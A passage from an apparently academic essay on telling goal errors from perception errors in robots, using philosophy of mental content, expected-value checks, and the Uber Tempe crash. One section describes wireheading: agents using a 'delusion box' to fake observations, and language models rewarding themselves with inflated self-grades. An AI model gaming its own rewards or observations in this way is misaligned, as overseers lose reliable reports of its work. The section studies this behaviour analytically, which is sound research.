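D is 0 when the new state meets the target and infinite when the game ends without meeting it. For an unreachable target, the estimate keeps growing. The evaluator has to train on unreachable targets to learn this, so Zhao drew half of the training targets from the same episode, a quarter from the agent's wider experience of the same task, and a quarter from targets the agent imagined.

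Zhao argues that reducing false beliefs about which targets are reachable reduces both goal misgeneralization and capability misgeneralization. To judge whether a target is reachable, an agent has to know what it can do and how, which is part of its capability. Better judgment also affects the agent's goals, because it makes the agent less likely to adopt a bad target. If that is right, correcting a belief can correct a goal, much as one would expect on the second view.

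The thesis is weaker evidence than it first appears. The argument takes up a few sentences, and Zhao says the work did not start from the distinction between goals and capabilities. The experiments on these agents measured errors in the estimates, how often agents chose impossible targets, and success on new tasks, but did not measure the two kinds of misgeneralization separately. The targets are also only steps toward a further end. An agent that heads for an unreachable square still aims to defeat the monster, just as the man in Williams's example still wants gin when he reaches for the petrol. Someone who reserves "goal" for the final aim would say that Zhao's evaluator corrects only beliefs. One remedy can also fix two different faults, as new glasses may improve both a person's driving and their choice of ripe fruit.

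*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* describes an overlap in the other direction. An image classifier learned to call skin tumours malignant when the photograph contained a ruler. It predicted malignancy well in its training data, but on more varied photographs it would fail at the job its users wanted it to do. The *Review* concludes that in real settings a wrong goal may often cause a capability failure.

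### If every misperception changed the goal

The second view can imply that no agent ever fetches the wrong thing because of a misperception. If we recompute the effective goal each time from whatever label the detector produces, every misperception changes the goal to match. A robot that mistakes a bowl for a mug in a moment of glare then has, for that moment, the effective goal of bringing the bowl, and it succeeds. Likewise, the man who mistakes petrol for gin would be aiming to drink petrol, even though he would stop after the first sip.

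This is close to one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate splits, in which the agent wants to do exactly what it does. They note that such an agent has no regret, meaning that its reward never falls short of the best available. A description that rules out mistakes can't help us sort them into kinds.

A narrower version avoids this by counting only stable errors. Let d(x, c) be the label that the detector gives to object x under viewing conditions c, such as the angle and the light. The stable effective goal is

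E_ε = {x : P(d(x, c) ∈ G) ≥ 1 − ε},

where the probability is over ordinary viewing conditions and ε is small. A bowl that passes for a mug only in a rare glare is not in this set, so fetching it remains a misperception. A bowl that passes for a mug from almost every angle is in the set.

Taking more views reduces a detector's occasional errors but reinforces its frequent ones. Suppose one detector labels a red bowl "mug" in 3% of views and another does so in 98%, with independent errors from view to view. If the robot takes three views and goes by the majority, the first detector's error rate falls to about 0.3%, while the second's rises to about 99.9%. For error rates around 50%, the definition provides no natural cutoff between the two kinds of error.

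Stability also matters to the comparison between Systems 1 and 2. System 2 can imitate System 1 because "red bowl" describes everything that System 1's detector gets wrong. If the detector's errors were random, System 2 would need a goal such as "mug, or whatever bowl the other robot happens to misread this time", which nobody would offer as an account of what a robot is pursuing. By contrast, we can use the goal "mugs and red bowls" to predict what System 1 will do in kitchens it has never seen.

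On this version of the view, one failed episode cannot show whether the selector's mistake about the cookie box belongs to an effective goal. An engineer would have to run the selector many times with the bowls, box and ramekin in different places. If its mistakes followed no pattern, they would be ordinary misperceptions. If it kept choosing the bowl by the ramekin wherever the ramekin stood, the system would have a stable effective goal that differed from the instruction. The engineer would still have to decide whether to call the selector's fault an error of perception or of goal.

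But stability alone does not settle whether an error is one of goal or perception. A colour-blind shopper who brings green apples instead of red ones makes a stable error, yet nobody concludes that he wanted green apples, because he would exchange them if someone told him their colour. The narrower argument therefore applies best to an agent like the kitchen robot, which cannot check its label against anything else.

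## What fixes the meaning of a detector's label

The kitchen robot's detector is wrong about the bowl only if the label "mug" means something that is false of bowls. The robot's log does not determine that meaning, as the renamed label M illustrates. The meaning might come from the detector and its training, in which case a label can be false whatever the planner does with it. Or it might come from how the planner uses the label, which would make it harder to separate a mistake about the bowl from a fault in the robot's goal. The two views first disagree about which of these fixes the meaning.

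Philosophers have debated a similar question about animals since at least the 1980s. An animal's brain contains signals that nobody has named, yet some seem to be about things in the world, such as prey. What a signal represents is its *content*. The most useful theories for thinking about detectors are *teleological theories of content*, or *teleosemantics*, according to which content depends on function (what something is for).

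### Why a signal must be able to be wrong

The simplest proposal is that a signal represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the problem with the example of someone who mistakes crumpled paper blowing down a street for a cat. The paper caused the person's "cat" signal, so on this proposal the signal represents cats or crumpled paper, and it was correct. The same reasoning would make every mistake correct. If "mug" means whatever makes the detector output "mug", and red bowls sometimes do, then "mug" means "mug or red bowl" and the detector never errs.

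Functions can solve this problem, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. Most of these philosophers favour the view that a part's function is the effect that led natural selection to preserve earlier parts of its type. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise did not help any ancestor survive, so it is not a function of the heart.

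Many teleosemanticists hold that learning, like evolution, can be the selection process that gives something a function, and one early definition of function also covered artefacts. A trained detector could therefore get functions both from training, which keeps the changes to the network that improve its score, and from the purposes of the engineers who set up the training.

### The frog that snaps at pellets

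A frog snaps at small, dark objects that move past its eyes. These are usually flies, but the frog would also snap at a BB pellet. Some state of its brain links the sight to the snap, and Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, lists the main candidates for what that state represents as a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing. A frog that snaps at a pellet has misperceived it if the state represents a fly or food, but not if the state represents a small, dark, moving thing. In that case, the frog has perceived the pellet correctly but got no food from it.

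Jerry Fodor argued that a detector's function cannot settle whether its label means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". Where nearly all small, dark, moving things are flies, a frog gets just as much to eat whichever of the two it snaps at. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, which is why we can say that hearts are for pumping and not for thumping, even though the two always go together. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this reply does not settle the frog's case. Being small, dark and moving set off the snap, and being nutritious kept the frog alive, so both properties helped to cause the selection.

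Bergman, following the philosopher Karen Neander, orders the candidates from "low" to "high". The frog responds to small dark things in order to catch flies, and it catches flies in order to eat. Low contents are close to what triggers the signal, and high contents are close to what makes the response worthwhile. Suppose a robot's detector labels 100 objects "mug", of which 92 are mugs and 8 are red bowls. If the label has a low content such as "mug-like thing", all 100 labels are true, but acting on a true label brings the person a mug only 92% of the time. If the content is "mug", only 92 labels are true, but acting on a true one always brings a mug.

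### Producers and consumers

On Neander's theory, a signal's content depends on the system that produces it. A sensory signal R has the content C if that system has the function of responding to C by producing R. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some ancestor had, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. The frog's signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving, so it is not mistaken when a pellet triggers it. Mistakes are still possible, since a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

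Neander's theory also has to rule out even lower-level contents, such as the pattern of light on the frog's retina. The frog's visual system responds to that pattern too, but nobody thinks the frog represents its own retina. Neander therefore adds the condition that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Bergman reports that several critics think this condition fails to solve the problem.

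Ruth Millikan and David Papineau look instead at the system that uses the signal, which they call its consumer. According to Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), when a consumer responds to a signal with some behaviour, the signal's content is the condition under which that behaviour achieves its purpose. His example is vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up, which helps them if there is an eagle. So the call means "eagle", even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. By the same rule, the frog's signal means that an insect is there, because snapping at a pellet achieves nothing.

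This recipe has the opposite difficulty, because it is hard to keep later conditions for the frog's success out of the content. An insect benefits the frog only if the frog swallows it, digests it and lives to reproduce. Papineau answers with the idea of a *specific function*, which he takes from Neander. Blood needs both the heart and the lungs to carry oxygen, but the heart's specific function is to pump, and if the lungs fail, the heart has still done its job. Likewise, the system that turns the frog's head and shoots out its tongue has the job of catching insects. If the stomach then fails to digest the insect, the signal was still correct. Papineau had earlier held that the frog's signal has no single content, but he changed his mind when he came to appreciate this idea. Bergman doubts that it is enough, because nothing else in the frog checks insects for poison, so the system's specific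 function might just as well be to catch insects that are not poisonous.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu tests the two kinds of theory against each other. The kimu are imaginary creatures that cannot see colour until a mutation lets some of them detect red. These kimu like seeing red and climb a hill each dawn to enjoy it. Their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at that hour, so the kimu that climb survive. Neander's theory implies that their new signal represents red. The consumer theories imply that it represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski thinks this is absurd, because a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag.

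Papineau replies that the answer depends on how many uses the signal has. If it only leads the kimu away from snorf, he sees little wrong with saying that it represents safety. If the same visual system also helped the kimu find apples and avoid blood, the condition that made all these activities succeed might well be that something red was present. A detector that serves only one planner with one goal is like the kimu whose signal has a single use.

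### The toad's T5.2 cells

The dispute is more detailed for the toad because biologists have traced part of the circuit. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018) describes how an earthworm crawling into view makes T5.2 cells fire in the optic tectum, a visual area of the toad's brain, and how this firing triggers prey-catching movements. One group of cells excites the T5.2 cells and another inhibits them, and both groups receive signals from the retina. The balance between excitation and inhibition makes T5.2 cells respond best to rectangles moving along their longer axis and to moving squares with sides no more than 43% of the width of the toad's snout. Collier calls such objects "wormy".

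The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* is wormy and makes the toad's T5.2 cells fire, but toads find it distasteful and it does not count as their prey. Neander concludes that the cells represent wormy things. She thinks contents should help scientists explain how the visual system works, and being prey plays no part in how this circuit turns light into firing.

Collier objects that "wormy" only partly explains the toad's behaviour. Someone who picks up an umbrella after looking at a barometer does so because they expect rain, even though rain did not move the needle. Snapping is likewise a sensible response to prey, and to a wormy shape only because such shapes are often prey. Collier therefore bases content on covariation rather than causation. The firing carries information about prey if it changes the probability that prey is present (P(prey | firing) ≠ P(prey)), and its content is whatever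 it has the function of covarying with. The firing can be an imperfect guide to prey as long as the meals outweigh the wasted snaps.

On this theory, the cells represent both "wormy" and "prey". Collier regards this as an advantage, because the first content explains how the toad sees and the second explains what it does. The drawback is that when a toad snaps at a red earthworm, we can't simply call the signal correct or mistaken, because it is right about the shape but wrong about the prey.

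### The coin detector that moved to Panama

Daniel Dennett's "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) discusses a device that is closer to a robot's detector. The "two-bitser" is the part of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters, or "two bits", and rejects other coins. When it accepts a coin, it enters a state that Dennett calls Q. It also enters Q, in error, when given a metal slug of the right size and weight or a Panamanian quarter-balboa, which is made to the same specifications as the American quarter. But suppose a company in Panama chooses the device to collect quarter-balboas. Q is then the right response to a quarter-balboa, and accepting an American quarter is an error, because the device's job has changed even though its mechanism has not.

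Dennett thinks that animals and people are in the same position, except that natural selection gave them their jobs, and that no deeper fact fixes exactly what their states mean. *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (Millikan 2021) traces Millikan's disagreement with him to whether interpretation or the history of selection comes first. Dennett starts with interpretation, which he thinks we apply to nature's designs just as we do to a person's mind, and which always leaves some freedom. Millikan starts with the history of selection, which she grants may be vague or ambiguous in places, but only locally. She adds that "indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history," so a gap in our knowledge need not be a gap in the facts.

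A detector's history is much easier to recover than a frog's. Engineers usually keep the training photographs, the rule for scoring the network and the documentation. Millikan points out that a clothes dryer's circuit diagram describes how the dryer is *meant* to work, so it is useful when the dryer breaks. Documentation that defines "mug" can likewise describe how the detector is meant to apply that label.

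If history fixes what a label means, two identical detectors with different histories can give the same label different meanings. Critics object with the example of Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a person that forms by accident. Because it has no history of selection, Swampman would have no thoughts, which many people find hard to believe. Fred Dretske answered by imagining a storm that assembles a copy of his old car in a junkyard. The needle on the copy's fuel gauge doesn't move, but he sees no basis for saying that the gauge doesn't work, since nobody designed it to do anything. His answer is more convincing for gauges than for people, and detectors are more like gauges.

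### Three detectors and one red bowl

The following verdicts are the author's own applications of these theories to robots, not claims by the philosophers. They concern three detectors.

The *annotated detector* learned from photographs that people had labelled. The photographs included red mugs and white bowls but no red bowls, so colour helped the network tell mugs from bowls, and training encouraged it to rely on redness.

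The *success-trained detector* learned without labelled photographs. It sends the planner one of several arbitrary symbols, and training adjusted both the detector and the planner whenever the person received the mug they had asked for. The robot learned to fetch whatever the detector assigned symbol 7. Its training kitchens also contained red mugs and no red bowls. Researchers have built agents with learned interfaces of this kind.

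The *reused detector* is an exact copy of the annotated one. A café owner installed it in a robot that loads the dishwasher. Mugs and the café's red soup bowls go on the top rack, and the owner chose this detector because its label "mug" applies to both.

The first two robots fetch a red bowl for someone who wanted a mug. The third puts a red bowl in the top rack, where it belongs. The table shows whether the label is true of the bowl and, for the first two robots, which kind of error follows.

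| What fixes the meaning | Annotated | Success-trained | Reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning that people gave the label | False: perception error | Nobody gave it one | False for its first makers, true for the café owner |
| What training favoured responding to (producer theory) | True: goal error | True: goal error | True |
| When the planner's action succeeds (consumer theory) | False: perception error | False: perception error | True |
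| What the label has the function of covarying with | True as "mug-like", false as "mug" | True as "mug-like", false as "mug" | True |
| The job we take the detector to have (the two-bitser) | False: perception error | False, if its job is to find mugs | True |

A producer theory does not clearly support the view that separate modules settle the question, even though it gives the label a meaning that does not depend on the planner. If training favoured a response to redness, that response is part of what the detector is for, just as responding to wormy shapes is part of what T5.2 cells are for, so the label is true of the red bowl. The same word in the goal would then also mean "mug-like thing", and since the person asked for a mug, the robot is after the wrong thing. Alternatively, the goal could keep its English meaning because it came from an English sentence. Then the label and the goal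 are each correct in their own terms, and the fault lies in treating them as the same word.

This verdict has two weak points. First, relying on redness may never have improved the detector's score in training. In that case it is a side effect, like the heart's thumping, so the label is false of the bowl and the robot has made a perception error. An engineer could get some evidence by removing the colour from the training photographs and checking whether the detector does worse on them. Second, Neander meant her theory for simple sensory signals, not for concepts. A defender of modular design could accept it for the network's early stages, which respond to edges and colours, and say that the final label is a word whose meaning comes from the people who use it.

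Consumer theories tie the label's meaning to the planner. They can still give the verdict that defenders of modular design want, but only if we can describe the planner's job without mentioning the label. If that job is only to satisfy the effective goal, no label is ever false. Papineau would presumably object that the frog's tongue is for catching insects, not whatever makes the frog snap, and that the planner is likewise for bringing mugs.

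The last column supports the view that splitting an agent into modules only replaces the question of whether an error is one of goal or perception with the question of what the detector's label means. Moving the detector to the café made a false label true without changing anything inside the detector.

Papineau's reply about the kimu suggests that a label's meaning would be steadier if the detector served several tasks. Suppose a robot uses its detector to fetch mugs, count them, wash them and keep them out of a toddler's reach. The label can't take its meaning from any single task, and the condition that makes all of them succeed is that the things labelled "mug" are mugs. Bergman makes a related argument about states that feed into many inferences, though he thinks it too strict to require that a true belief ensure the success of *every* desire it serves. For instance, a mug may be too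 hot to wash but still correctly labelled.

Learning might also give a label a more specific meaning than "whatever triggers it". Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore small dark things that follow the pop of a BB gun. It seems natural to say the frog has become better at recognising flies, which implies that its signal was about flies all along. By the same reasoning, a detector that stops labelling red bowls "mug" after the person hands one back seems to have become better at recognising mugs. But the meaning may instead change as the triggers change, a possibility Bergman credits to Peter Schulte. In that case, we can infer from the correction what the label means now, but not what it meant when the robot fetched the bowl.

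### Whether a label needs exactly one meaning

Philosophers disagree both about which theory of content is right and about what the right theory should imply about the frog. The serious candidates for what the frog's signal represents range from what triggers it to what benefits the frog. Bergman thinks the best explanation for the disagreement is that the signal has several contents. Each is a real standard that comes from the history of the frog's ancestors, and the dispute is only over which one to call "the content".

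Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, holds that such a theory must account for both the work we expect contents to do and the contents people actually ascribe. He argues that several contents do this work better than one. We expect a content to set a standard of correctness, make sense of behaviour and match what the signal indicates. "Insect" makes better sense of the snap, but the signal indicates specks more reliably, so a theory that leaves out either content loses something. He suggests that people ascribe different contents because each person has noticed a different part of the truth.

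Bergman considers three objections to the view that a signal can have several contents. First, truth is usually all or nothing, whereas such a signal can be correct in one respect and incorrect in another. He replies that being correct need not be the same as being true, but concedes that he must then explain how we can call representations true. Second, scientists tend to ascribe a single content, which he suggests may be a convenient shorthand. Third, the basic theory he defends allows contents that hardly anyone accepts, such as an image on the frog's retina. He does not decide whether to tolerate these contents or adopt a stricter theory.

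He has also withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2021 he compared the frog's signal with vague words such as "bald", which work well enough without a precise meaning. By 2024 he had concluded that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, because a signal with several contents has a definite list of them, while there is no definite list of the precise meanings "bald" could have. His case now depends more on the argument from disagreement, which is not strong by itself. Philosophers disagree about many questions that have answers, and their intuitions about frogs may be unreliable.

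In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga objects to accepting several contents for one signal. If a simple signal in an insect has no single content, the same may be true of many unconscious states in the human brain, which would conflict with much of cognitive science. Combining the candidates into one content does not help either. Certain neurons in a dragonfly fire when a small target crosses its view and guide a pursuit that catches prey 95% of the time, but no scientist says that they represent a black, small, nutritious, non-poisoned, fitness-enhancing mosquito.

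Artiga proposes choosing, from the properties that explain why the consumer succeeded in the past, the one that best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why the dragonfly's target is small, dark and nutritious, but being small does not explain why it is a mosquito. On this proposal, symbol 7 might mean "mug", since being a mug explains why an object has a handle, holds a hot drink and satisfies someone who asked for a mug. The red bowl would then be a perception error. But "drinking vessel" would explain nearly as much, and the verdict depends on whether there is a fact about which explanation is best.

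The argument that a label has several meanings at once is weak for the annotated detector, because people already agree about what "mug" means and chose the word for that reason. It is stronger for the success-trained detector, because nobody intended symbol 7 to mean anything and its training supports both "mug" and "mug-like thing". If symbol 7 has both meanings, the robot that fetches the red bowl has correctly perceived it as a mug-like thing and misperceived it as a mug, and no further fact determines whether its error was one of goal or of perception.

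## Whether the planner treats a label as evidence or as the target

Suppose we settle what the label means, and "mug" is false of the red bowl. The planner might still either take the label as evidence of where the mug is or aim at whatever carries the label. If it uses the label as evidence, it picks up the bowl by mistake, but if it aims at the label, it gets what it was after, which is closer to how the second view describes the kitchen robot. The difference should show in behaviour, because only a planner that uses labels as evidence has a reason to check them.

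### What a second look is worth

Two objects are on the counter, and exactly one is the mug. The detector has labelled one of them "mug", and the label is right with probability 0.7. The robot gains 10 points for bringing the mug and loses 5 for bringing the other object. It can also take a second look, which loses it 1 point and reveals which object is the mug.

A planner whose goal concerns the object expects 5.5 from grabbing at once (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5) and 9 from looking first (10 − 1), so it looks first. A planner whose goal is the label counts the task as done once the arm holds the object labelled "mug". It scores grabbing at once as 10 and looking first as 9, so it never looks.

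More generally, let p be the probability that the label is right, r the value of success, w the cost of a wrong object and c the cost of looking. For a planner whose goal concerns the object, looking is better than grabbing when

(1 − p)(r + w) > c.

The left side is the chance that the label is wrong multiplied by what the robot gains from finding out in time. In the example it is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, well above the 1 that the robot loses by looking again. But if the label were right more than about 93% of the time, the same planner would grab without a second look. An observer who sees one such grab therefore learns little about how the planner treats the label.

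An observer can learn more by changing the stakes. Suppose the other object is a bottle of drain cleaner, and bringing it has a utility of −100. A planner whose goal concerns the mug should look even when the label is 99% reliable, because the expected gain from looking, 0.01 × 110 = 1.1, exceeds the penalty for looking. A planner that aims at the label would still grab the object without looking.

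A planner can also ignore the stakes because it takes every label as certain. Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026) complain in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* that many robot systems treat the answers of vision-language models as "infallible oracles". As the table shows, such a planner may have a goal that concerns the mug and still never look.

| Planner | Expected score for grabbing | Expected score for looking first |
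|---|---|---|
| Goal is the mug, label counted as 70% reliable | 5.5 | 9 |
| Goal is the mug, label counted as certain | 10 | 9 |
| Goal is whatever carries the label | 10 | 9 |

An engineer could tell the last two planners apart by giving both the detector's true error rate. The planner that had treated the label as certain would start checking the object, but the planner that aims at the label would not, because the error rate doesn't change which object carries the label.

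The example also assumes that the second look is always right. Suppose it is right with probability q, independently of the first. If q is 0.9, looking and then following the result is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 − 1 = 7.5, which is still better than grabbing. If q is 0.75, it is worth 5.25, and the planner should grab. If the detector's error is stable, another photograph will nearly always repeat it, so a planner that knows this would not take one even if its goal is the mug. The test is therefore weakest on stable errors, which are also the errors that best support the second view. To test those, the robot would need a different kind of check, such as feeling for a handle or asking the person.

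### Agents that alter their own observations

A planner that aims at the label can also make the label appear. If taping a picture of a mug to the bowl would make the detector label the bowl a mug, and this took less effort than crossing the kitchen to the real mug, the planner would tape the picture to the bowl.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, work out the extreme case by giving an idealised agent a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets it rewrite its observations before it receives them. When the world produces the observation e, the agent receives d(e), and it chooses the function d as part of its action. Initially, d leaves every observation unchanged.

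One of their agents learns by reinforcement, and its observation includes its reward, a number between 0 and 1. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth at least P. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), since the agent can never get more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box once P > 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

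Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is closer to a planner that aims at a label. It scores 1 when its observations meet a test, and each step of delay halves the score. Suppose that fetching the mug takes six steps, while faking the sight of a delivered mug takes two and works with probability P. Fetching has an expected score of 2⁻⁶ and faking has one of P × 2⁻², so the agent fakes the delivery once P exceeds 1/16. Faking it requires replacing what the sensors report, so the agent also stops seeing the kitchen.

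An agent that seeks knowledge does not use the box consistently, because observations it programmed itself teach it nothing about the world. Ring and Orseau present all this as informal arguments about agents with unlimited computing power and complete control of their inputs. Few robots have anything like that control. But an engineer could draw on the argument for a sharper test than the second look, by giving the planner an easy way to change the label without changing the object and seeing whether the planner uses it.

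Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that the trouble comes from defining the goal on observations. He proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment and then score the states in that model. In his main example, the environment has three on/off variables. The agent can observe two of them, and can also overwrite its view of those two. It scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. Hibbard proves that the agent does not overwrite its view, because the environment makes an unpredictable change in 1% of steps, and an agent that overwrote its view would gradually lose track of the third variable and score less.

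This agent keeps looking for the same reason the mug-seeking planner looks again, and it stops under the same condition. Hibbard notes that in an environment without randomness, an agent that had fully learned the environment would gain nothing from further observation.

An agent whose goal is defined on its model of the world can still be wrong about what is there. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) gives the example of a pistol on a table. If he models it as a hair dryer, he may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He wants dry hair throughout, so the error looks like one of perception alone, much like that of Williams's man who mistakes petrol for gin.

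Someone also has to connect the goal to the right part of the model. Hibbard's designer writes a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent must find the structure in its model that fits. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains how this can go wrong. One model may record 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another records it as (0.1, 0.9). If an engineer swaps the models and leaves the scoring rule unchanged, the rule will reward the opposite behaviour. Scoring the agent's beliefs prevents it from gaining by faking its observations only if the scoring rule reads those beliefs correctly, so the problem with the label M recurs inside the agent's model.

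Some experimental evidence suggests that trained systems pursue a signal when they control it. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. When summarising news articles, models rewarded by their own grades soon received rewards of about 0.95, while their accuracy stayed near 0.05.

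The comparison between the conditions matters more here than the high grades. Grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. Someone who saw only the self-rewarded models might have attributed the whole gap to pursuit of the grade, although more than half of it also appeared without that incentive, as overconfidence. The same caution applies to a robot that trusts a false label. Africa and Ting could separate the two explanations because they kept the grading step the same and changed only whether the grade affected the reward.

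### Robots that check and robots that do not

Oloo and colleagues built VAP-TAMP, a robot system that takes another look when its observations are uncertain. Its planner stores what must be true before each action and what should be true afterwards. Before the robot picks up a cup from a table, for instance, the cup must be on the table and the robot's hand must be empty. The robot photographs the scene and queries a vision-language model about each condition in five different wordings, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?" If the answers disagree, the robot queries the model for which way to move to get a clearer view, moves that way and tries again. If they agree, it queries the model about whether the view was good enough, and moves if the answer is no. When a condition turns out to be false, the robot corrects its record of the scene and makes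 a new plan.

In 100 trials of household tasks on a real robot, VAP-TAMP succeeded in 88%, against 76% and 69% for two earlier systems. Those systems also differed in other ways (one had no motion planner), so the gap does not measure the value of looking again. A simulated experiment isolates the effect of the checks better, though the robot could not change its viewpoint. Success averaged 66.5% with checks before and after each action, 53.0% with checks only after, and 41.5% with checks only before.

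VAP-TAMP seems clearly to treat labels as evidence, because it checks them. But a stable error would probably get past its checks by producing the same wrong answer to all five wordings of a question. The checks also don't show that the planner's goal concerns real objects. Oloo and colleagues define the objective as maximising the probability that the final "symbolic state" satisfies the goal, and their program ends by comparing the goal with the robot's own record of the scene. After each action, the program writes the expected result into that record before checking it against a new photograph. The programmers made this check compulsory, but if the symbolic state means the record, a planner free to skip the check would have good reason to do so, because the record already shows success.

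TiPToP, the packing robot described earlier, plans its whole movement from one pair of images and carries it out without looking at the scene again. It succeeded in one of five trials at putting red cubes on a plate, while a vision-language-action model succeeded in all five. Shen and colleagues explain that TiPToP cannot retry after a slipped grasp.

TiPToP's planner has no "look" action, so its failure to look is not evidence that labels satisfy its goal. Shen and colleagues say they kept the design simple to see how far planning once could go. They propose rerunning perception after each object is in place, and later letting the planner reason about uncertainty and move the camera to see hidden areas. Either change would alter the robot's behaviour without changing a goal such as On(crackers, tray).

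A defender of the second view could reply that the upgrade changes the robot's effective goal, because a packet would then have to pass for crackers in several camera images instead of one. That is true by definition, but it implies that a better camera routine gives the robot a new goal, which seems an odd way to describe the upgrade.

Even with a "look" action, TiPToP might rarely benefit from using it to check labels. The vision-language failures counted earlier came to about 3.5% of its trials. With the payoffs from the mug example, a second look would prevent an average loss of 0.035 × 15, or about 0.5, but lower the payoff by 1. So even a planner whose goal was the crackers themselves would grab without a second look. This comparison is rough, since TiPToP's trials had no such payoffs and some detection errors may have done no harm.

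Other planners treat labels as evidence without ever checking them. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a planner that turns a vision-language model's outputs into probabilities and uses them to update its beliefs, but leaves reasoning about the value of a further look to future work.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) describes a robot that gathers more information only when its uncertainty passes a threshold, such as by moving its wrist camera from 0.5 to 0.2 metres away. *When to Make a Decision* (2026) proposes a similar rule, in which a robot can inspect an object more closely when confidence in a detection is low and ask for clarification when it finds several similar candidates. A robot with a fixed threshold responds to the detector's reliability but not to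 the stakes, so it would inspect a doubtful mug as often as an equally doubtful bottle of drain cleaner. Its response to the detector's confidence is still good evidence that it does not simply aim at the label, since a planner that did would have no use for that confidence.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. A test operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had labelled her. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* contains that record, and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains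 its conclusions.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then assigned many of these objects a "goal". For example, something labelled a vehicle in a traffic lane would usually get the goal of driving along that lane. These were the car's predictions of other road users' goals, so a wrong one was a mistaken forecast rather than an error in the car's own goal, which is the kind of error the kitchen robot might make.

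The software predicted an object's path from the object's goal and past locations. Whenever the object's label changed, the software stopped using the locations recorded before the change. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as standing still. It considered such an object a possible obstacle only if the object was directly in the car's path.

The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour and was roughly 350 feet away when it first detected the woman.

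| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser sensor, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
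| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The effect of dropping the history is visible at 4.2 and 2.6 seconds. Each time the label changed, the software treated the woman as a new object with no past and predicted that she would stay where she was. When the label then stayed the same, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would. But she was walking across the road towards the car's lane.

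At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. By then, the hardest braking the design allowed could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had designed the software to respond in that situation with an audible alert and a gradual slowdown instead of hard braking. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

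Unlike TiPToP, this car kept taking new observations. It relabelled the woman several times in under five seconds, but each new label removed the evidence from earlier observations. Her past positions were useful whatever she was, since an object that has been moving across the road will probably continue to do so. Software that uses labels as evidence therefore has to keep the data it gathered under old labels as well as make new observations. The path predictor resembled the planner that counts a label as certain. Nothing in the record suggests that the car aimed at any label or could influence which one it received.

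The NTSB gives three joint reasons why the car mispredicted her path:

- The classifier never labelled her a pedestrian.
- The history rule discarded her past positions whenever her label changed.
- The software had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk that it could assign to a pedestrian.

The classifier's fault is the most obvious perception error, although even here the label's meaning matters. "Bicycle" correctly described what she was pushing, but the path predictor used it to mean someone riding along the lane, which was false. The history rule is harder to categorize because it governed how one part of the software used another part's output, without producing a false label or setting a goal. The missing crossing goal was a gap in what the software expected of pedestrians, so despite the word "goal", it is closer to a false belief than to a wrong aim.

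The rule that held back braking is the closest thing to a fault in the car's goal. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly detected that a collision was imminent. A better label at that moment would not have changed the rule, which kept the car from braking hard because the software's designers had given weight to avoiding false alarms.

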